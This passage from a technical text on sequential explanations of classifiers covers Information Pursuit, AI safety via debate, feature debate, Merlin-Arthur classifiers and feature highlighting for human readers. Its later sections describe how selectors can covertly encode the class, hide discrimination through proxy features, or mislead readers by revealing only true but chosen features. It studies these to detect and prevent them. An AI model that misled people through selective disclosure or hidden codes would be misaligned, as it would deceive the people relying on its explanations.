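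In one example the input is a handwritten "6". The first patch, near the centre, contains part of a vertical stroke, and the model gives "1" the highest probability. The second, slightly lower, contains a horizontal stroke, and the probability shifts to "2", "3", "6" and "8". After four patches the model gives "6" a probability of over 90%. The sequence shows that "1" was the leading prediction at first and which patches changed it, which a heat map of the final prediction wouldn't show.

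The length of an explanation depends on the queries as well as the task. To reach 99% confidence on MNIST digits, the model needs an average of 21.1 single pixels, 5.2 patches of 3 × 3 pixels, or 4.6 patches of 4 × 4. The 4 × 4 patches give the shortest list but reveal the most pixels, about 55 compared with 21 for single pixels. For headlines, the model uses about 199 queries on average. A headline and its short description contain only 8.6 of the 1,000 vocabulary words, so most of the explanation consists of absent words. Listing the words present, with a note that the rest of the vocabulary is absent, would give more information in far less space.

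### Training a network to choose

Sampling from the autoencoder is so slow that classifying the MNIST test set takes weeks. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, replace it with two neural networks. The querier takes a history and returns the next query. The classifier takes a history and returns a probability for each class. They train both networks together, repeating these steps:

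1. Take a labelled example and reveal the answers to a random selection of queries.
2. Have the querier choose one more query, and add its answer to the history.
3. Have the classifier predict the class from the enlarged history.
4. Adjust both networks to lower the cross-entropy loss, −log P̂(y), where P̂(y) is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class.

Mutual information doesn't appear anywhere in this procedure, yet the best possible querier follows the same greedy rule as before. For a given history s and query q, the average loss is

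H(Y | q(X), s) + the classifier's error.

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after the answer. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the classifier's, which is never negative and is zero if the classifier is exactly right. With a perfect classifier, only the first term is left, and

H(Y | q(X), s) = H(Y | s) − I(q(X); Y | s).

The choice of query can't change H(Y | s), so the query with the highest conditional mutual information gives the lowest loss. In the example with four classes, the even split gives an average loss of 1 bit and the uneven split gives 1.19 bits. The result is greedy because training calculates the loss after exactly one more query, so a query that only helps later doesn't lower the loss.

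The proof covers the ideal querier and classifier, for every history that can occur in training. Real networks only approximate them, and all but very small query sets have too many possible histories to learn. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore train first on random histories and then on those that the current querier produces, which are closer to those that arise in use. On most of their data sets, this second stage improved accuracy for a given number of queries.

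### Accuracy against number of queries

The table shows how Variational Information Pursuit performed on seven data sets. The last column gives the accuracy of a standard network that receives the raw input. All accuracies are percentages.

| Data set | Queries available | Average number used | Accuracy when it stops | Accuracy with every answer | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1,000 | 195.9 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 86.5 |
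| CUB-200 (birds) | 312 | 18.8 | 75.2 | 76.3 | 82.7 |
| MNIST (digits) | 676 | 6.3 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 676 | 20.3 | 91.6 | 95.8 | 98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 676 | 19.4 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 49 | 9.8 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 49 | 12.8 | 75.2 | 78.8 | 79.8 |

Stopping early lowers accuracy by 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points. On the headlines, birds and clothing, the choice of queries lowers it much more. A model given the words in a headline without their order reaches at most about 71% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for a language model given the text. Converting the clothing images to black and white for the queries removes detail.

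On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy when it stops is within two points of the standard network's, closer than on any other data set, but the explanations for the two CIFAR data sets are the least selective. Each query reveals an 8 × 8 patch of a 32 × 32 image, so ten patches can cover up to about 60% of it. Carter and colleagues kept only 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images with almost no loss of accuracy, but their search used the whole image and the model's prediction, while Information Pursuit has to choose each patch without access to its contents.

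The classifier's confidence also seems unreliable. On the clothing images, runs were meant to stop at 99% confidence. They used an average of 19 of the 676 queries, so nearly all the runs must have reached that level, unless some other limit stopped them. If the probabilities were accurate, about 99% of the predictions should have been right, but only 87% were. A display of the changing probabilities shows what the classifier computed, but readers shouldn't take them as the chance that it is correct.

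The new version takes 0.11 seconds per query on MNIST, compared with 47 for the original. Their accuracy is about the same overall, though across different numbers of queries the original did better on the birds, headlines and digits, and the new version on the clothing and Japanese characters. Both clearly beat random queries, and on these five data sets they also beat reinforcement learning, which trains a selection policy by trial and reward.

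The benefit of choosing queries well is clearest in diagnosis, where each query asks about a symptom. On artificial patient data with 200, 300 and 400 diseases, Variational Information Pursuit was 68%, 60% and 51% accurate after 20 questions, 7 to 13 percentage points better than the best alternative. On two small collections of real online consultations, with about 500 training cases each, a method that models the data in full was slightly more accurate.

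Symptom checking is also a case of dynamic feature selection, in which a system decides which feature of each case to measure next because measurements can be expensive, slow or uncomfortable. Researchers in that field use the same rule of maximising conditional mutual information, and they can divide each test's expected information by its price if prices differ. They aim to reduce the number of measurements, whereas a sequential explanation is kept short to save the reader's attention. In dynamic feature selection, it is also easy to check that the model ignored a feature, because nobody measured it. With an image classifier, the whole photograph is available, so the same claim holds only if the software really withholds the unrevealed parts.

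### Using the size of a prediction set for language models

A large language model can also act as the querier and classifier, as in 20 Questions, where one model tries to identify an animal from another model's answers. Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, found that the entropy rule works poorly here because language models are often much too confident or not confident enough. The entropy of the model's probabilities stayed about the same throughout the game, even though each answer should have narrowed the choice.

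They replace entropy with the size of a conformal prediction set, a set of classes designed to contain the right one with a stated probability. They run the model on labelled examples and find a probability threshold that the correct class exceeds in, say, 90% of them. For a new input, the set contains every class whose probability exceeds that threshold. For example, if the correct animal gets a probability above 0.04 in 90% of the labelled games, the set for a new game contains every animal above 0.04. An overconfident model gives correct answers low probabilities too often, which lowers the threshold and enlarges the sets.

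The next question is the one that makes the average set smallest. Chan and colleagues justify this with an inequality from earlier work,

H(Y | X) < λ + (1 − α′) log E[|C(X)|],

where |C(X)| is the size of the set and λ and α′ depend on the chosen coverage, the number of classes and the number of calibration examples. A small average set therefore guarantees low entropy, but the question with the smallest sets isn't always the most informative one. Suppose 16 animals are equally likely and each set contains all the animals still possible. A yes-or-no question that halves them leaves 3 bits and an average set of 8. An open question that identifies four of the animals individually, but gives the same answer for the other twelve, leaves only 2.69 bits. Its average set is 9.25, so the new rule rejects it.

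The results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, were nevertheless better with the new rule. The comparison includes Uncertainty of Thought, a method that looks several questions ahead but works only with yes-or-no answers:

| Method | Type of answer | Average number of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thought | Yes or no | 13.6 | 57% |
| Entropy rule | Yes or no | 11.4 | 31% |
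| Set-size rule | Yes or no | 11.9 | 37% |
| Entropy rule | Free text | 10.0 | 65% |
| Set-size rule | Free text | 10.6 | 83% |

Chan and colleagues point out that their method with free-text answers is far more accurate than Uncertainty of Thought. Most of that difference comes from the free-text answers, since a sentence can contain much more information than a "yes". With yes-or-no answers, looking ahead beats both greedy rules by 20 points or more.

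The 90% coverage guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the sequence of questions in a single explanation. A guarantee for one particular sequence would need many calibration examples with that same sequence, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. Chan and colleagues therefore guarantee coverage on average over randomly generated sequences of the same length, but their rule doesn't choose its sequences at random. They leave a guarantee for the chosen sequences to future work.

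They also tested the method on medical exam questions, with one language model as the doctor and another as the patient. It was more accurate than the entropy rule in internal medicine and paediatrics and about equal in neurology, where only 36 cases were available for calibration. However, they made each patient's list of questions from the facts in that patient's file. A question about iron stores is on the list only because the file mentions them, so its presence may itself be a clue. At the end, the model also writes a paragraph to explain its decision. Unlike the list of questions and answers, this paragraph is a post-hoc explanation, and nothing ensures that it is faithful.

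### Handling uncertain answers in medical images

In medical imaging, a separate network usually answers the queries from the image, and some of its answers are little better than guesses. Ordinary Variational Information Pursuit treats a guess like a clear finding. Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis*, estimate how uncertain each answer is, partly by running the network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its output varies. Their explicit method uses these estimates to hide the most uncertain answers from the classifier. Their implicit method gives the querier the uncertainty of every possible answer, and training penalises it for choosing queries with wrong answers.

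The implicit method was about 5% more accurate than the ordinary one on average and used 20% fewer queries. On one set of skin images, it was 90.4% accurate with 23.5 of the 38 queries, while a model that used all 38 answers was 81.2% accurate. More answers can therefore make a prediction worse if many of them are wrong. On a set of breast ultrasound images, though, the implicit method used 6.96 of the seven queries, so it barely shortened the explanations.

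In one ultrasound example, the ordinary method first received a correct answer that pointed to a malignant tumour. It then chose two queries whose answers were uncertain, and both answers were wrong, so it predicted a benign tumour. The implicit method chose more reliable queries first and predicted correctly.

The improvement weakens the explanation in a way that Nahiduzzaman and colleagues don't discuss. The software calculates the uncertainty of every answer from the whole image before the first query, and the querier uses all of these figures. Its choices no longer depend only on answers that the reader has seen. Suppose malignant tumours tend to have blurred edges, which make the query about edges uncertain. The querier might then avoid that query mainly for malignant tumours, and the classifier could learn to treat its absence as a sign of cancer. There is no evidence that this happened,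 but ordinary Information Pursuit rules it out. (Other methods use selectors that see the whole input from the start, where this risk is much greater.)

### Faithfulness by construction

In the 2022 paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe their explanations as "guaranteed to be faithful and fully explain a given prediction". Part of this claim is correct, because the classifier receives only the revealed answers, and no post-hoc method can offer as much. For any other input with the same answers to those queries, the querier will make the same choices and the classifier will make the same prediction. The revealed answers are therefore a sufficient set, however the other answers change. Proving a similar property for verified explanations takes hours of computation, and the proof covers only small changes.

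The explanation also describes the model's process accurately. If it lists a check for a yellow belly after one for beak shape, the model made those checks in that order, even if the querier was poorly trained and a more informative query was available.

These explanations also show which features the model did not read for a given input. If a lender's model followed Information Pursuit and never queried an applicant's age, age could have affected that applicant's result only through answers correlated with it. An auditor would still need to check other applicants, since different answers lead to different queries. A verified explanation, by contrast, can omit a feature that the model uses because the loop happened to test that feature early.

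The guarantee doesn't make the set minimal. If the first answer is "it is a bird" and the second is "it is a penguin", the second is enough by itself. A minimal sufficient set would leave out the first answer, so it would no longer describe what the model did.

The guarantee also doesn't explain how the model combines the answers. Knowing that a bird has a yellow belly and a buff back doesn't show why the classifier raised the probability of one species from 0.3 to 0.8, or whether the yellow belly alone would have been enough. The 2022 version of the method uses Bayes' rule to update the previous step's probabilities with each new answer. In the 2023 version, the classifier usually receives a list with a place for every answer and zeros for those not yet revealed, and it calculates the probabilities afresh at each step. The steps show when each answer became available, but the list doesn't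 record that order, so the same answers in any other order would give the same final prediction.

The changes in probability are therefore no better evidence of how much each feature contributed than the bars in the Titanic charts, because both depend on the order of the features.

A more serious problem is that nobody can see how the answers are produced. In the bird experiments, a neural network answers every query using the whole photograph. The individual labels in the data were unreliable, so the researchers replaced them with one set per species. If most photographs of a species showed black wings, they labelled all of them that way. A network trained on these labels might learn to recognise the species first and then infer its typical features, including some that aren't visible. The explanation would then present features of the belly as evidence for the species, even though the network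 had inferred them from the species. Chattopadhyay and colleagues train their autoencoder on the network's answers instead of the original labels, so that it can allow for the network's mistakes. This improves the predictions but doesn't show what the network based each answer on.

Answers can also be wrong. On the skin images used by Nahiduzzaman and colleagues, the network that answered the queries scored 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, yet the best model was correct about 90% of the time. Some of its correct diagnoses probably rest on false statements about the image. Such an explanation is faithful to the classifier, which did use those statements, but it would misinform a doctor who relied on it.

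Pixel patches avoid this problem because they are part of the image itself, but they are harder to interpret. Users therefore have to choose between understandable and trustworthy answers.

The 2022 paper's comparison with attributions is less convincing than the guarantee. The researchers used two attribution methods, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, to choose as many patches per image as Information Pursuit had used, and then had the autoencoder predict the class from each selection. On MNIST, accuracy was 96.8% with Information Pursuit's patches and 88.0% with those from the better attribution method. On the clothing images, it was 85.6% with Information Pursuit's patches and 88.4% with DeepSHAP's. The attributions explained a different network, whereas Information Pursuit had chosen its patches using the same autoencoder that made the test predictions. The test therefore shows which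 patches are most useful to the autoencoder, not whether the attributions are faithful to their own model.

The model does make its queries in this order, but other orders are possible. A different set of queries, or a querier trained from another random start, could give another sequence for the same bird and reach the same species. Each sequence still describes how its own model reached the prediction, but it doesn't show which features of the bird matter most in general. The first query is the best one on average for all birds, and may be of little use for this one.

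### Reading a text from left to right

Some models already impose an order on their input. A decoder-only language model, the type behind most chatbots, uses causal attention, which means its calculations at each token can draw on that token and earlier ones but not on later ones. *Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain text classifiers built from such models. The classifier normally makes its prediction at the last token. *Progressive Inference* applies the same final layer at every earlier token too, which gives a prediction for each prefix of the text with almost no extra computation.

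In the simpler version, which needs only one pass through the model, each token's contribution is the change in the score for the chosen class:

φ_i = p_i − p_{i−1}.

This is a Break Down chart in reading order, and it has the same weakness, that the credit each piece gets depends on the order. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", the first sentence would probably get most of the credit because the second adds little that is new. If the reviewer had swapped the sentences, "I really liked it" would probably get most of the credit.

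Hiding features causes less trouble here than in most methods, because the beginning of a text is much more like ordinary language than a text with random words masked. Partial inputs can still be unusual for a classifier trained only on complete texts. Kariyappa and colleagues treat each intermediate prediction as an approximation of the model's output when the rest of the text is masked, and note that the error can vary with the position, the length of the text and the model.

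The claim that the sequence shows how the model reached its decision is weaker here than for Information Pursuit. Nothing at the tenth token depends on the eleventh, but researchers add the intermediate predictions, and the model doesn't use them to reach its final one. At the last token, it uses its internal calculations for all the earlier tokens. Suppose the prediction becomes "negative" at the tenth token and stays there until the hundredth. The first ten tokens are enough for that prediction, but the model still processed the other ninety and may have relied on them, whereas with Information Pursuit it would have stopped at ten.

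The method also reveals words in the order they were written, rather than searching for informative features, so decisive words may come last. But it works on existing classifiers without new training, a query set or any loss of accuracy.

Kariyappa and colleagues see the single order as a limitation and propose a second version. It masks random parts of the text, runs the model many times and collects the intermediate predictions from each run. A weighted regression then turns these predictions into approximate Shapley values, with a masking scheme designed to give each set of visible tokens the right weight. They tested both versions on GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned for seven text classification tasks, and report that the attributions did better than earlier methods in tests that remove words and measure the effect on the output. The second version gives better attributions because it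 averages over many sets of tokens, but its scores no longer show how the prediction changed as the model read the text.

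## Features revealed by someone who wants to persuade

In Information Pursuit, the querier sees only the answers to its earlier queries and has no stake in the result. A lawyer, or a company defending its model, can see every feature and wants the reader to reach a particular conclusion. They can mislead the reader by choosing which features to reveal, even if everything they say is true.

Suppose a judge starts with even odds and has to decide whether a claim is true from a file of ten yes-or-no features. Each feature is independently "yes" with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. This file has three yeses and seven noes, so the full evidence favours "false" by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. A persuader who wants the judge to answer "true" reveals only the three yeses. If the judge treats them as a random sample of the features, the odds become (0.7/0.3)³, or about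 13 to 1 in favour of "true".

A judge who knew the persuader's rule would be much harder to fool. If the persuader shows three yeses whenever the file has them, the judge will see three yeses for 99.8% of files when the claim is true and 62% when it is false. Seeing three yeses therefore gives odds of only 1.6 to 1 in favor of the claim.

Another remedy is to let an opponent reveal features too. With three features each, the judge sees three yeses and three noes, and the odds are even. With four each, the first persuader runs out of yeses and has to reveal a no. The judge then sees three yeses and five noes, which favours the right answer by about 5 to 1.

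### A debate in pixels

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed contests of this kind as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Their one machine-learning experiment used MNIST digits:

1. Two players see the image, but the judge doesn't.
2. Each player names a digit. The researchers decide in advance which player is honest, and the other has to name a wrong digit.
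3. The players take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, up to a total of four or six. They can't change a pixel's value.
4. The judge sees only these pixels and chooses whichever of the two digits it scores higher.

The judge is a neural network trained beforehand on random selections of nonzero pixels. To choose each pixel, a player simulates 10,000 continuations of the game and checks each outcome with the judge. The honest player wins on an image only if it beats all nine possible lies, so the results measure how well it does against a liar who always picks the most effective lie.

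In a harder version, the liar doesn't name a digit in advance. The judge chooses among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counts as a win for the liar. The honest player's win rates were:

| Pixels | First to move | Labels fixed in advance | Labels not fixed | Judge alone, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 83.8% | 51.0% | |
| 4 | Liar | 86.7% | 68.4% | |
| 4 | Average | 85.2% | 59.7% | 48.2% |
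| 6 | Honest player | 87.4% | 67.4% | |
| 6 | Liar | 90.4% | 81.5% | |
| 6 | Average | 88.9% | 74.4% | 59.4% |

Part of the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% comes from narrowing the judge's choice from ten digits to two. A fairer baseline would give the judge random pixels and the same two digits. But the honest player also does better than the random-pixel baseline when all ten digits remain possible, so the choice of pixels must help too.

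Fixing the labels in advance matters because a liar who hasn't named a digit can wait to see which wrong answer the revealed pixels suit. Moving second is an advantage for a similar reason. The judge responds only to the final set of pixels, so the order matters only because it affects what each player knows when choosing. Irving and colleagues point out that the second player could copy any winning strategy the first player had by ignoring the previous move on each turn.

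Liars succeeded most often when they claimed a digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were more evenly spread. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause is the rule that players may reveal only nonzero pixels. Much of a 5 lies where an 8 would also have ink, so a liar can find real pixels that fit both. An honest player could disprove the 8 by showing a black pixel where the 8 needs a white one, but the rule forbids it. The verified explanation of a "2" by Wu and colleagues included black background pixels because they can rule out other digits in this way.

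Another weakness is that the judge was trained on random pixels, so it treats pixels chosen by a liar as if they were a random sample. The simulated analyst in the anomaly experiments has the same fault.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Players could describe the image in words, but each could reveal only one pixel. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he in effect admits that she is right. The possibility of revealing a feature can therefore discourage lying even when nobody reveals it. The researchers, who only played the game informally, report that lying was extremely difficult for players who knew it.

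### How many turns the truth needs

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turns the pixel game into a mathematical model called feature debate. Two players each answer a question with a number between 0 and 1, then take turns revealing features, N each. The judge's final estimate is the average answer over all cases that match the revealed features, which is the partial-input score v(S) under conditional averaging. The player whose answer is closer to that estimate wins.

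Players in this model never lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey justify this by assuming that the judge can check one feature per debate and punish a lie that the opponent points out.

They prove that if the true answer depends on at most N features and each player has N turns, the best strategy for both players is to give the true answer, because either one can reveal all the relevant features whatever the other does. With fewer turns, the guarantee can fail completely. For example, in the XOR model with two fair coins, the true answer is 0 when both coins are 1. If each player has one turn, an honest player who answers 0 can reveal only one coin, and an opponent who answers 1/2 can stall by revealing an irrelevant feature. The judge's estimate then stays at 1/2, so the opponent wins.

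In every feature debate, going second is at least as good as going first. Suppose one player wants a high estimate and the other wants a low one. If both play optimally, the estimate is at least as high when the player who wants a high estimate goes second as when that player goes first.

### Later debates about images

More recent debates have largely stopped using raw pixels. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two models argue over a question about an image that the judge can't see. The models describe what they see instead of revealing parts of the image. Unlike a revealed pixel, a description can be false, so the judge depends on the opposing debater to challenge it.

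*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) keeps the alternating reveal of features and uses it to explain an existing classifier. One player argues for the classifier's predicted class and the other for its second choice. They take turns contributing a feature, here a learned pattern in the classifier's internal representation of the image. Each player scores the features so far with its own small classifier, so the same feature can count in favour of the prediction for one player and against it for the other. The exchange ends when the players agree or when new features add little to the earlier ones.

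Kori and colleagues report that these exchanges are more faithful to the classifier than conventional explanations. Their claim that an exchange can also convey the classifier's reasoning process is harder to accept. A substitute model trained to imitate the classifier connects the features to predictions, and the order of the features comes from the players, which learn by reinforcement which one to contribute next. Agreement between the players isn't necessarily a good sign. Kori and colleagues train them to disagree, and therefore interpret frequent agreement as evidence that the features meant for one class also carry information about the other.

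### Selectors that signal the answer

A selector can also mislead a reader when it is trained to help the judge. Suppose a selector network takes a whole image and passes one piece of it to the judge, a classifier, and both are trained to get the class right. The classes are "boat" and "island", and sea and sky are equally common in both. The selector could learn to send a piece of sea for every boat and a piece of sky for every island, and the classifier could learn this code and be right every time. A reader would then see sea given as the reason for "boat", although the presence of sea doesn't help distinguish boats from islands.

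Every revealed piece is real, and the classifier relies on it. The selector's choice of pieces carries the information, and this choice depends on the whole image, unlike a query in Information Pursuit.

In a sequential explanation, the selector can also signal the class through the order in which it reveals features. Even if it reveals the same two features for every input, it can show one first for boats and the other first for islands. A classifier that takes account of the order could then infer the class from the order alone.

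In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) use an adversary to try to prevent signalling. The names in the title come from a type of proof system in complexity theory. Merlin selects features to help the classifier, Arthur, find the right class. Morgana, the adversary, selects features from the same inputs to make Arthur choose the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them sent a feature, and may answer "don't know".

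Under these rules, the sea-and-sky code stops working. Morgana sends the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur learns to answer "don't know" when shown either sea or sky, so Merlin can't use them either. Merlin then has to send something that Morgana can't find in pictures of the other class, such as part of a hull.

Two error rates, measured on test data, describe how well this works:

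- Completeness: in each class, Arthur answers correctly on Merlin's features with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: in each class, Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class with probability at most ε_s. "Don't know" doesn't count as an error here.

If both error rates are low, the guarantee is that Merlin's features are usually informative by themselves. Its measure is average precision. Take a random input and the features that Merlin selects from it, then find another random input that contains the same features. Precision is the probability that the second input belongs to the same class as the first. For the sea-and-sky code it would be 1/2, although Arthur is always right. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

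precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, α describes how good Morgana is, and κ describes how awkward the data are. If all three equal 1 and both error rates are 5%, precision is at least 90%.

The relative success rate α compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on inputs where a convincing feature exists. Morgana only has to be about as good as Merlin at finding the features he uses. If she is much worse, low soundness errors may just mean that she failed to find the weakness in a code.

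Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the asymmetric feature correlation κ with an example of 14 images in two classes. The first class has six images with one fish each and one image with six pieces of fruit. The second has six images with one piece of fruit each and one image with six fish. Each particular fish or piece of fruit appears in exactly one image of each class, so seeing it gives no information about the class. Yet if Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second, Arthur can be right for 12 of the 14 images. Morgana can exploit this strategy only in the two six-object images, because only they contain the kind of object that signals the other class.

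Both error rates are then low, at 1/7, but precision is only 1/2. The bound is still correct, because κ is 6 for these images and lowers the guaranteed precision to 0.36. But nobody knows how to calculate κ for a realistic data set. It can't exceed the largest number of features in one input, but that limit is too high to be useful if any set of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ is moderate. They suspect that even when a data set contains a code like fish and fruit, Merlin would find it hard to discover, but they haven't proved this. The theory also covers only two classes and requires every input to have one correct class.

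One experiment tested whether Merlin could hide discrimination. It used census data to train a classifier to accept only men, allowed Merlin to reveal one feature and penalised him for revealing sex. Without a soundness requirement, he revealed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could still discriminate. With the requirement and the same penalty, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A larger penalty made him hide it again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

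This is good evidence that the adversary can expose a code, but the researchers had first removed marital status and relationship from the data. When these features were included, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex because they are correlated with it. The guarantee rules out codes that the selector invents, but it doesn't rule out proxies that already exist in the data.

The second experiment compared the theoretical bound with measured precision on pairs of MNIST digits. The measured precision was always above the bound, as it should be if the assumptions hold. The bound was close to the measured value for large selections of pixels and far below it for very small ones. Measuring precision requires other images with exactly the same selected pixels, and there are few of these. One selection from a "4" appeared in 13 images and one from a "2" in 16, all of the right class.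 The comparison supports the assumptions for these digits but provides little evidence about data without exact matches.

### Signalling through what is missing

Leaving a feature out can also convey information. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. Temperature determines which drinks matter, so it is always important. But if the software replaces unselected features with zero, the selector can leave temperature out on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a zero means "warm". The explanations for warm days then omit temperature, even though the predictor uses that information.

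On synthetic data with a feature of this kind, two earlier selectors, INVASE and L2X, identified it as important only about 51% and 58% of the time. This fits the theory that a selector can omit the feature in half of all cases without losing accuracy. REAL-x, another earlier method, avoids the problem by first training the predictor on randomly chosen sets of features, so that it can't learn a code from the selector. Hide&Seek trains both networks together but replaces unselected features with random values drawn from the data, so a replaced temperature looks like any other. REAL-x and Hide&Seek both had a median success rate of 100%.

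Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that drawing each random value separately can create unusual combinations, which a predictor might learn to recognise. They found no sign of this in correlated data, where Hide&Seek still identified the feature more than 99% of the time. They say this leakage would be impossible in theory if features were either fully kept or fully replaced and the random values were drawn conditionally on the selected features.

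That may be too strong, because a selector can also signal with the true values it keeps. Suppose a label equals one fair coin, and a second, independent coin is irrelevant. The selector always hides the first coin. It keeps the second when it matches the label and otherwise replaces it with a random value. The second coin in the modified input now matches the label 75% of the time, although the predictor can't tell which values are replacements. Training would probably avoid this code, since revealing the first coin gives perfect accuracy, but it might be more likely to settle on such a code when the honest explanation needs many features. Merlin's opponent would help here by looking for this kind of weakness.

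### What a reader infers from the selection

People can also learn something from the choice of features. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that sees all the features of a case and reveals at most k of them to a person, who then makes the decision. The algorithm and the person want the same result. If σ is the rule that chooses which set of features I to reveal, two kinds of reader draw different conclusions:

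- A naive reader uses only the revealed values: P(X | X_I).
- A sophisticated reader also asks why the algorithm revealed these features: P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I).

The judge in feature debate is naive by this definition because it ignores why the players chose their features, even though it handles the probabilities correctly.

An algorithm designed for one kind of reader can fail badly with the other. In one example, the first feature is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or an odd number such as 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm may reveal only one feature, and it reveals the first if the two add up to an odd number and the second otherwise. A sophisticated reader who sees that the first feature is 1 knows that the sum is odd, so the second must be 0. The same reasoning recovers both values in the other three cases. A naive reader who sees the first feature guesses 4.5 for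 the second, and the squared error averages 10.25 over the four combinations. Always revealing the second feature would reduce that error to 0.25.

The best rule for a sophisticated reader is a code. It is harmless when both sides know it, but nobody could understand the explanation without the codebook. Finding the best code is NP-hard, even when the features are yes-or-no and the algorithm reveals only one. For a naive reader, the algorithm can try every set of up to k features, which is practical when k is small. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

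When the features are independent and binary, the best choice for naive readers is to reveal the most surprising values. Suppose a case has 100 features, each present with probability 0.2, and the algorithm can reveal ten. It checks them in a fixed order and reveals the first ten that are present. The formulas of Guo and Spiess for large numbers of features then give a total squared error of about 9.6 for a naive reader and 8.0 for a sophisticated one, compared with 14.4 if the algorithm reveals the same ten features for every case. The sophisticated reader does better because the algorithm usually has to check about fifty features to find ten that are present, and a reader who knows the order of the search can infer that the features it passed over are absent.

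Revealing another true feature can make a naive reader's judgement worse. Suppose two binary features are never both 1, and the other three combinations are equally likely. In the actual case both are 0. A reader who sees neither feature gives each a 1/3 probability of being 1, for a total squared error of 2/9. If the algorithm reveals that the first is 0, the reader raises the probability for the second to 1/2, and the error rises to 1/4. Revealing both would remove the error, but a greedy algorithm that stops when the next step would increase the error would reveal neither.

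Guo and Spiess also ran a simulation with data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. The simulated reader estimates a home's market value and its other characteristics from the revealed features. The algorithm can't reveal the market value itself. An error of 1 is the result with nothing revealed:

| Features revealed | Same features for every home, chosen greedily | Most unusual values of each home | Chosen greedily for each home |
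|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing features for each home clearly helps this reader, but showing the features with the most unusual values does worse than showing a good fixed list. Those features may have little to do with the home's price.

Strangely, ten features give a smaller error than all 43. Guo and Spiess explain that weakly related features add noise to the reader's estimate. A more important reason is probably that the greedy algorithm is given each home's market value and picks the features that move the reader's estimate towards it. If a home is worth more than its features suggest, the algorithm can show mainly the features that make it look expensive. An algorithm without the price could hardly do better than revealing everything. Selecting features this way is again a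 form of signalling, and it works on a reader who isn't aware of any code. Given a false price as its target, the same algorithm could steer the reader towards that instead.

The simulation had no human participants. Guo and Spiess also approximated a sophisticated reader, who did better than the naive one on most artificial data but slightly worse on the real homes. They attribute the worse result to a model of the housing data that was only roughly right. Inferring too much from the selection can therefore make readers do worse when their model of the data is wrong. Guo and Spiess leave to future work algorithms whose aims differ from the reader's, but note that deception would then come mainly from omitting relevant information, since the revealed values are still true.

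### Does the order affect people?

Psychologists have long known that the order of information can influence judgement. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) looked for such effects in two studies with 713 participants, who gave feedback on a model's outputs and explanations. Changing the order of the outputs, within or between sessions, had only small effects on the quality of the feedback and on how much people agreed with the model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants saw several types of explanation, and the order made little difference to their performance with each.

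Neither study varied the order of the features within an explanation, and no experiment seems to have done so while keeping the features the same. The small effects in the first study are mildly reassuring, but its participants judged one output after another, which is a different task from forming a single judgement step by step.

The order of the features could affect even an unbiased reader who is free to stop early. Suppose a reader of the earlier file, with three yeses and seven noes, takes each feature at face value and stops once the odds reach 10 to 1 in either direction. This reader would stop after three features, accepting the false claim if the yeses came first and rejecting it if the noes did. Reading all ten features would lead to odds of about 30 to 1 against the claim in either order.
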